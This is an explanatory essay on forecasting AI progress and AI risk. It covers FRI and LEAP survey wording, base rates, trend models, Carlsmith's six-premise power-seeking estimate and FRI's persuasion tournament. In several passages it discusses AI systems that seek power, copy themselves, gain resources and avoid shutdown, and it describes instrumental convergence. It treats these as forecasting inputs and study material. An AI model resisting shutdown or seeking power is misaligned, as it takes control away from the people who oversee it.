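One criticism was that the question had no "none of these" option. Somebody who expects AI to barely improve by 2030 could only choose the slow scenario, which already involves a good deal of progress. An FRI researcher replied that panellists were choosing the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that a longer list would have made the survey more tiring. This is a fair defence of the question but not of the announcement, because if "slow" includes a world where AI has stalled, then 28% is not the chance of the world that FRI described. The researcher agreed to add the "best matching"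 qualification to the report.

The more serious objection was that FRI had asked for the percentage of LEAP panellists who would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than the probability of each scenario. Suppose Priya is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", 49% "moderate" and 28% "slow". She writes 23% for "rapid", although she is sure that most panellists will choose something else. Jonas thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so spectacular that every panellist chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. On average he expects 23% of the votes to go to "rapid", so he may write 23% too, but only he has a 23% credence in rapid progress.

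Whether Jonas should write 23% depends on how FRI scores his forecast. That is his best answer if FRI penalises the squared gap between his forecast and the vote. If FRI penalises the absolute gap, his best answer is 0%, because he thinks that probably nobody will choose "rapid".

By early December 2025, FRI had corrected both the report and the announcement. The corrected result is that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The experts did not forecast a 23% chance of AI curing cancer by 2030.

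FRI had a good reason to involve the panel, because nobody can measure "the general level of AI progress" directly, but FRI can count the panel's votes in 2030 and pay the people who predicted them well. It could have kept this advantage and still got a probability by asking how likely "rapid" was to win the most votes.

### LEAP's question about AGI

LEAP's spring 2026 question about AGI is better in this respect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so the median answer of 80% is a probability.

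The definition is also fairly exact. The system has to be commercially available, so a secret laboratory prototype doesn't count. It has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025, which keeps the target from moving as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. The cost limit rules out a system that beats every lawyer but costs six times as much.

The test is demanding because the system has to pass it in every mainly non-physical occupation. Suppose AI outdoes the best professionals in all of them except psychotherapy, where most clients do better with a human therapist. AGI wouldn't exist under a literal reading of LEAP's definition. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

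In other ways LEAP's test is easier to pass than the one in the researcher surveys, because it leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people. Yet the AI researchers' 50% date for passing their harder test is 2042, while LEAP's median date for AGI is 2050. This may be partly because the researchers forecast what will be feasible, while the LEAP experts forecast what companies will sell and other experts will accept. The groups also contain different people, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to wording.

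Letting a majority of the panel decide whether AGI exists is sensible, because checking the definition would otherwise take thousands of tests. But forecasters then have to predict the panellists' opinions as well as the technology. AGI might exist for years before most panellists accept that it does, or they might announce it too early out of enthusiasm. The panel may also no longer exist by 2060, and if it does, most of its members will be different people.

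A careful definition can easily change when it is restated, as FRI's own summary shows. A footnote in it puts the arrival of AGI in the first year in which a commercial system exceeds "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but the "vast majority" of tasks is a lower bar than 90% of the tasks in every occupation, and the footnote omits the cost limit. It also dates AGI from the first such system, whereas the main text dates it from the panel's agreement.

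### A median that applies only if AGI arrives

LEAP's result implies that experts give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The 50% figure is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers this and the other figures by a fifth.

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
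| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, the unconditional median is roughly 2057.

Seven years is not a huge difference, but the error grows with the chance of "never". Suppose Lena gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century, with a median of 2055 if it does. Tomas gives it only a 30% chance, with a median of 2040 if it arrives, because he thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall. He therefore gives AGI a 15% chance by 2040 and at most 30% by 2055, when Lena gives it 45%. He has no unconditional median before 2100. Someone who compares only the two conditional medians will wrongly conclude that Tomas expects AGI 15 years sooner than Lena does.

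### A checklist for wording a question

Before putting a number on a claim, or arguing with somebody else's number, it helps to check five things.

- What exactly has to happen? Give a threshold that two people who dislike each other would apply in the same way. "A tenth of humanity dies" passes and "a catastrophe" does not.
- By when? "By the end of 2060" is a date, while "in the long run" lets a forecaster wait forever to be proved right.
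- Who decides? Published statistics are best where they exist. Otherwise, name a panel, say how large a majority it needs, and ask for the probability of that verdict rather than for the expected share of votes.
- What is the forecaster assuming? MIT FutureTech's experts judged 18 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends, but only five if people take reasonable, cost-effective precautions.
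- What happens to the question if the event never occurs? Ask for the chance that it occurs at all before asking when.

The assumption most likely to cause confusion about AI timelines is that nobody will deliberately pause development. A pause is no longer a remote possibility. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Suppose Nadia and Owen both give AGI a 60% chance by 2045 without a long pause and a 20% chance with one. Nadia puts the chance of a long pause at 10%, and Owen puts it at 60%. Her overall credence in AGI by 2045 is then 56%, and his is 36%. They agree about the technology, so the disagreement they should discuss is the political one, about how likely a long pause is.

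A question about when an event will happen can go wrong if the event may never occur. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had to say how many years it would take for full automation of labour to become 50% likely gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years. Some had evidently entered enormous numbers, most likely because they meant "never" and had no other way to say it.

### Three questions in place of "AI will go well"

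Nadia's hope that "AI will go well" has no threshold, date or judge, and it combines several things that could turn out differently from one another. She replaces it with three questions.

1. If a majority of a named expert panel agrees by the end of 2050 that AI has been transformative, will the median person's income worldwide in 2060 be at least four times its 2025 level after inflation, according to the World Bank?
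2. On the same condition, will the share of the world's people living in democracies in 2060 be at least as large as in 2025, according to the Varieties of Democracy research project?
3. Before the end of 2060, will AI cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within any five-year period, in the judgement of a majority of the same panel?

She first wrote "twice" in the income question. But income doubles in 35 years if it grows by 2% a year, which might happen without transformative AI. She raised the threshold to fourfold, which requires growth of about 4% a year. She asked about median income because average income could rise sharply even if all the gains went to the owners of a few companies.

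If the panel doesn't agree by 2050 that AI has been transformative, the questions about income and democracy are void. The catastrophe question has no such condition, because AI could kill a great many people without first transforming the economy. If nobody is left to judge it, the answer is yes, but the forecasts can't be scored.

The answers to these questions won't prove that AI caused the higher incomes or the survival of democracy. Nadia could ask the panel to rule on causation too, but the ruling would depend on what would have happened without AI, and the panellists might never agree. So she accepts a slightly different question that somebody will be able to answer. Owen may have the same three credences as Nadia and still refuse to say that a rich world with fewer democracies has "gone well", and statistics published in 2060 won't settle whether it has.

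## Building a first estimate

Mei expects AI to turn out either wonderfully or terribly, and she would like to replace that feeling with numbers. She starts by estimating the chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2050. She can count how often similar things have happened, extend a current trend, or split the claim into steps and estimate each one. These methods can give very different answers, and people tend to make different mistakes with each.

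### Base rates

A base rate depends on the reference class, the group of past cases that a forecaster counts. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, forecasters judged in 1988 which of 21 candidates would declare themselves nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and North Korea did so within 25 years, so the base rate was 14%. If the researchers had asked about all 200 or so countries, it would have been 1.5%. The smaller class is more useful because its members had something that could lead to a bomb, such as a weapons programme or the capacity to start one, while the larger class includes places like Iceland and Fiji, which were never likely to build one.

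No class fits transformative AI that well. Here are four ways for Mei to count.

| What she counts | Record | Chance by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations of society since farming began | 2 in about 12,000 years | 0.4% |
| Transformations of society since 1760 | 1 in 266 years | 9% |
| Years of AI research, with an optimistic starting point | 70 years without success | 25% |
| Years of AI research, with a sceptical starting point | 70 years without success | 12% |

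The first row counts a year in the Stone Age the same as a year with millions of scientists at work, so 0.4% is probably too low. The second begins just as the industrial revolution started, which guarantees at least one success and raises the rate.

The other two rows use Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed t times in a row, the rule gives a chance of n/(t + n + 1) of at least one success in the next n tries. AI research got its name at a workshop in 1956, 70 years ago, and 24 years remain until the end of 2050. Counting each year as one try, the chance is 24/95, or 25%. But the rule assumes that a reasonable estimate in 1956 would have given the first year's research a 50% chance of success. If that estimate were 1% instead, the denominator would be 193 and the answer would fall to 12%.

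Mei could also count how many past forecasts of AI came true. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Every such forecast whose date has passed was wrong. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasters, but it is a poor base rate for AI itself, because if one of the forecasts had come true, nobody would still be asking when AGI will arrive.

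Other reference classes concern what happens after AI arrives. Some writers point out that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, and argue that more intelligent machines could come to control ours. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. A more reassuring class is earlier technologies that people feared, none of which has killed a tenth of humanity, although none of them could make its own plans.

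When several classes fit, Mei should first check that they answer the same question. The chimpanzee class, for example, can't help her estimate the date of arrival. She should then ask which shared feature would produce the outcome, and settle on her classes before calculating anything, so that she can't keep the one whose answer she likes. If she still can't choose, she can average their estimates. The four rows in the table average 12%, which is a reasonable starting point for somebody who knows nothing about what AI can do today. The gap between 0.4% and 25% is also a reason not to hold 12% very firmly.

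People often underestimate how much a base rate adds up over a longer period. If years are independent, an event with a yearly chance of f has a 1 − (1 − f)^T chance of happening at least once in T years, so 1% a year becomes 63.4% over a century. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between two bets. They could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which a tenth were red, with each marble going back into the bag. Most people preferred the first bet, although the second has a 52% chance of winning.

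Forecasts of nuclear war show something similar. In 1997, 34 forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within various periods. The "constant risk" rows below extend each group's ten-year figure using the formula.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Constant risk | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
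| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant risk | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The experts' answers fit together well, but the other forecasters' 100-year figure is far below what their ten-year figure implies. Some of them may have expected the world to become safer. Averages over people who disagree also rise more slowly over longer periods than one person's credences should, so the mistake is probably smaller than the table suggests. Still, Tetlock and colleagues found the same tendency in forecasts about individual countries. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years raised that figure too little for ten and 25 years.

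### Extending a trend

Extrapolation uses current trends in AI, which base rates ignore. It assumes that a quantity will keep growing in a known way and that the event will happen when the quantity reaches a known level. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a simple example. The leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters find this extrapolation somewhat silly because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. They also don't know how much revenue would indicate AGI.

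They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Their main model is more elaborate and has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments and learning from them, until it can replace every human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself, perhaps until it far surpasses people at almost everything.

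To estimate when the automated coder would arrive, the forecasters began with measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to the level they thought an automated coder would need. They allowed for the possibility that spending on computers and staff might slow down, that AI might speed up AI research, and that each doubling of the horizon might be easier or harder than the last. They ran the model many times with different values for these inputs to get a range of dates. Some values came from data, and the forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

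A simplified version shows how much the guesses matter. Suppose the best AI has a horizon of ten hours, and the first doubling takes four months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, mentions that an automated coder might need a horizon of one month of work or a hundred years.

| Later doublings | Time to reach one month | Time to reach 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 14 months | 31 months |
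| Each takes four months | 16 months | 57 months |
| Each takes 10% more time than the last | 19 months | 116 months |

The three assumptions give nearly the same date if the required horizon is a month, but they differ by seven years if it is a hundred years. The first few doublings give little evidence of which assumption is right. In the full model, Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034 when he assumed steady doublings instead of accelerating ones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this one assumption can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

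In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of relying on time horizons, and add two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One uses revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If uplift was only 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months, so that error in estimating current uplift would move the forecast by a year.

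METR's simpler model, by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, doesn't use time horizons and has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Kwa estimates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If that share is f, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining tasks and finish all the tasks 1/(1 − f) times as fast, or twice as fast at 50% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The share rises along an S-shaped curve with "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Kwa guesses that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On that guess, and at the current growth rate of about 13-fold a year, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, not counting any speedup from AI helping with its own development.

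His median date for 99% automation is 2032. But he built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses and the structure of the AI Futures model, so the two models' broad agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be. Neither date is for transformative AI, so Mei still has to estimate how long automated research would take to change farms, hospitals and factories. Epoch AI, a research institute, covers such effects in its economic model GATE, but warns that GATE's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its general lessons.

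The range of dates from a simulation is also too narrow, because it covers uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the model is wrong. The AI Futures forecasters learned this from their previous model, which contained a bug and ignored the tendency of research to get harder. Eli Lifland therefore moved his median for the automated coder from the new model's late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The group has changed its dates several times since. In its latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), all the forecasters expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows its development.

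People's ranges are usually too narrow as well. In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for 98% intervals on quantities such as US egg production. About 43% of the true values fell outside the intervals, when only 2% should have. After seeing their results, the students tried again with new questions and still missed roughly a fifth. Those were facts that could be looked up, and there is no reason to expect people to do better on the arrival date of a new technology.

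As a rule of thumb, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests guessing that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. A trend that began in 2019 might then continue into the early 2030s, so it provides useful evidence about 2030 but very little about 2060.

### Breaking the claim into steps

Carlsmith used the third route to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power in ways nobody intended. His argument has six premises, and he estimated the probability of each assuming that all the earlier ones are true. He uses "capable planning systems" to mean AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, and makes plans with a realistic understanding of what gaining power would achieve.

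| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build capable planning systems | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
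| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The steps show where his doubts are. He gives the third premise only 40%, partly because he expects testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. For the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than humans losing control. A reader who thinks testing will fail can replace the 40% with 80% and get a total of 10%.

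In May 2022, about a year after releasing the estimate, Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10%. He didn't update the six published probabilities, so they don't show which premise he had changed his mind about.

Small differences in the probability of each step compound when the steps are multiplied. Six steps at 0.7 each give 12%, six at 0.8 give 26%, and six at 0.9 give 53%. Few people can say whether their credence in a vague premise is 0.8 or 0.9, yet the choice doubles the answer. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

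Critics also object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps pushes the answer down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six obstacles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, which comes to about 2%. Trump's win can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the calculation was flawed because it kept the chance at 50% for every obstacle. A candidate who has cleared four obstacles is evidently stronger than he first looked, so his chance of clearing the fifth should be well above 50%.

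Forecasters make this mistake when they don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute shows how large it can be. Ten superforecasters gave a median chance of 8% that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, their median rose to 18%. Suppose a forecaster shares those medians and gives AI a 40% chance of beating researchers at those projects. The chance of both is 40% × 18%, or about 7%. If he forgets to update and multiplies by 8% instead, he gets about 3%. The same assumption moved the median of the survey's eight experts only from 20% to 20.5%.

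The objection has two other parts. People hesitate to give any step 95% or more, so adding steps lowers the product even when the steps are nearly certain. The conclusion may also come true by a route that isn't on the list. Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound for this reason. For example, somebody might release a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

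A careful forecaster can correct these faults in how people fill in the steps. If she conditions each step on the ones before it and adds the missing routes, the product has no built-in bias. Carlsmith points out that leaving the steps out is also risky, because some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a single overall guess can hide that.

Experiments support him on this. In Bar-Hillel's study, most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would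 suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first, even though the second event can't be more likely because it adds a condition to the first. In this error, called the conjunction fallacy, an added detail makes a story easier to believe even though it makes the story less likely to be true.

A vivid story of AI taking over or ending poverty can make that future seem more probable than it is, while a list of the premises it depends on can make it seem too unlikely. Mei should estimate the probability both ways. If she gets 20% from the story and 2% from the premises, she can look for the premise that she doubts when it is written down but takes for granted when she imagines the story.

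Adding missing routes also needs care, because splitting an outcome into cases can raise its total estimated probability. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler published an experiment in which students estimated what share of US deaths have unnatural causes. Their answers averaged 32%. Other students estimated accidents, murders and other unnatural causes separately, and their answers added up to 53%. A long list of ways for AI to cause a catastrophe can inflate the total in the same way.

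Leaving cases out causes the opposite error. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems", to which people gave 8%. Another group saw the list without several major causes. "All other problems" now covered those causes too, so it should have received 47%, but this group gave it only 14%. Anything missing from Carlsmith's premises, or from an optimist's list of things that could go wrong, will probably get too little weight too. The best protection is to divide the good futures as finely as the bad ones and make the whole list sum to 100%.

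Optimists who use this method should be equally careful. Owen could say that AI will go well only if it works, stays under control, doesn't start a war, leaves people with an income, survives a political backlash and isn't captured by a dictator. If he gives each condition an 80% chance and multiplies them, he gets about 26%. The remaining 74% includes many futures that are disappointing rather than terrible, so it overstates the chance of disaster.

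### Mixing the models

Mei now has several answers and no strong reason to trust only one. She can treat each as a model of the world, estimate how likely it is to be roughly right, and average the models' probabilities using those weights. She considers three models of whether transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035.

In the first model, current trends continue and automated research speeds them up, so the chance is 70%. In the second, progress slows because money, chips or data run short, and the chance is 15%. In the third, today's methods lack something essential and only the long historical record is informative, so the chance is 2%. She weights these models 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

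0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 15% + 0.2 × 2% = 34%

None of the models gives a figure close to 34%. That figure describes Mei's uncertainty about which world she lives in. She can estimate figures for other dates in the same way.

| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | 0.4 | 25% | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Progress slows | 0.4 | 3% | 15% | 45% | 80% |
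| Something essential is missing | 0.2 | 1% | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| Mixture | | 11% | 34% | 56% | 76% |

The mixture is much wider than the first model alone. Mei's median is in the mid-2040s, but she gives an 11% chance to arrival by 2030 and a 24% chance to no arrival this century. Her 80% interval runs from about 2030 to some time after 2100. Narrowing it would require an argument that one of the models deserves less weight.

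Mixing models works only if they could fail for different reasons. The AI Futures forecasters also use weights to combine three methods, but each method extrapolates a trend, whether in time horizons, coding uplift or revenue. If AI progress stalls, all three will probably give dates that are too early, so the mixture still needs something like Mei's second and third models.

To find out which assumption matters most, Mei changes one at a time. If she lowers the weight on "trends continue" to 0.1 and splits the rest between the other models in the same proportions as before, her chance of arrival by 2035 falls from 34% to 17%. If she raises that weight to 0.7, the chance rises to 52%. Changing that model's figure from 70% to 50% or 90% lowers or raises the total by 8 points. The third model hardly matters for 2035, because raising its figure from 2% to 10% adds less than 2 points. It matters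 more for 2100, where raising its figure from 25% to 60% would add 7 points.

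## Why informed forecasters stay far apart

Changing the weight on one model could triple Mei's credence in transformative AI by 2035. Some well-informed people give probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe that differ by a factor of more than 100, and they still disagree after weeks of listening to each other. FRI has tried twice to find out why, first with a large tournament and then with a small group of people chosen because they disagreed.

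### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters took part, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

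A prize for correctly predicting extinction would be useless, because nobody would be alive to collect it. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the prize money instead rewarded things like persuading people, predicting smaller events that might come first, and guessing what other participants would say. FRI can immediately score a guess about other people's answers, even when the question is about 2100.

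In the table below, a catastrophe is the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Median chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and the experts in those rows are AI specialists. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and cover experts of every kind. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

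Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. They would find this puzzling if the participants weighed evidence as probability theory recommends. A superforecaster at 0.4% who meets a capable specialist at 3% has learned something, even if both have read the same arguments, and should usually move a little. The result is less puzzling if people mostly look for evidence that they are right, and feel freer to do so when any outcome will come too late for them to be embarrassed by a mistake.

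Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain some of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI will exist by 2070, and their median probability of extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is still only a third of the AI experts' estimate, which they gave without being asked to make that assumption.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. There would be little reason to expect this if they disagreed only about AI. They may differ in how fragile they think the world is. They may also differ in how they put words into numbers, since a person who writes 5% when she means "unlikely" will report more risk on every subject than a person who writes 0.1%.

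The tournament was a fairly weak test of whether argument can change minds. Participants had 59 questions to cover. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought this spread the discussion too thinly. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where notes seemed hastily written and feedback usually took more than a week. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

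McCluskey also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories and universities. Either way, sceptical readers could reasonably say the two sides never had a proper argument.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

FRI's second attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4.

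Eleven of the participants were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters and two of them domain experts. In the tournament, all eleven had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1%, and they had stood out for their careful reasoning. The other eleven participants were "concerned". They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and FRI expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. FRI began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

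Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than Nadia's definition, because a permanent dictatorship that kept everybody fed would not count.

| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
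|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

We can infer very little about wider opinion from the size of this gap, because FRI deliberately left out people whose estimates were between 1% and 10%. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, which is inside the excluded range. Estimates also varied within each camp. By the end, the most worried sceptic (2%) and the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%) almost agreed, while the highest estimate among the sceptics was 20,000 times the lowest.

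The news probably did more than the debate to bring the two groups' medians together. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like being persuaded by an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

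FRI also asked for the chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, so the dispute was not about whether a few people might survive in remote places.

FRI considered whether the two camps disagree because they misunderstand each other, expect different things by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or have different general outlooks on the world.

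### Did they understand each other?

Many readers of the tournament results had thought misunderstanding was the most likely explanation for the disagreement. FRI therefore asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why AI could transform the world this century, and invited them to question AI risk experts from DeepMind, a UK government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and each tried to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

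At the end, FRI asked everyone to list the best arguments on each side. The concerned participants listed these arguments for the sceptics' side: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is very hard, the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and people have kept other dangerous technologies under control. The sceptics' own list was similar but added that 2100 may be too soon.

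The sceptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group sees fast progress, companies with good reasons to be careless, and no known solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They also described instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI achieve almost any goal.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics missed the argument, held by at least one concerned participant, that survival also requires many things to go right. The omission is important if each side sees its own preferred outcome as the one that needs a long run of luck. The sceptics also credited the other camp with an argument it rarely made, that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even when they are unlikely.

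FRI calls this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, which seems about right. It is only moderate because FRI's own researchers judged how well the summaries matched, and because a person can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But it is hard to argue that the sceptics had not done the reading. If too little effort was still a problem, it was more likely on the concerned side, where the median participant put in less than half as many hours.

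### What they expected by 2030

Perhaps the two camps disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years, and would agree once they saw what happened. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's credence in catastrophe. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe that their answers implied if the event did not happen.

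The last two columns of the table give each camp's median credence in an existential catastrophe if the event happens, and then if it does not. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row aren't exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if yes / no (concerned) | Risk if yes / no (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
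| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Developers must test AI models before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The camps expected different things by 2030, and their forecasts on compulsory testing differed by 70 percentage points. But learning the answers to the 2030 questions would hardly change what either camp thought about 2100. FRI calculated that the answer to one of the best cruxes, the question about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, would on average close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

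Most of that small expected convergence came from the case in which evaluators did not find these abilities. The concerned participants would then worry slightly less, because several years would have passed without the abilities appearing. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if evaluators did find them, but they thought this had only a 1% chance of happening.

One possible reason the cruxes had so little effect is that a sceptic at 0.1% can't coherently expect to move far. She can assign at most a 10% chance to ending up above 1%. Another is that 2030 was only seven years away, while 2100 was 77 years away.

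Forecasters can also picture the same event differently. A concerned forecaster who hears that an AI has resisted shutdown might imagine it outwitting a government, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory test in which its behaviour barely met the definition. One sceptic said that even a positive finding would probably lead people to work harder on safety. Some concerned participants agreed, and said this would make them less worried.

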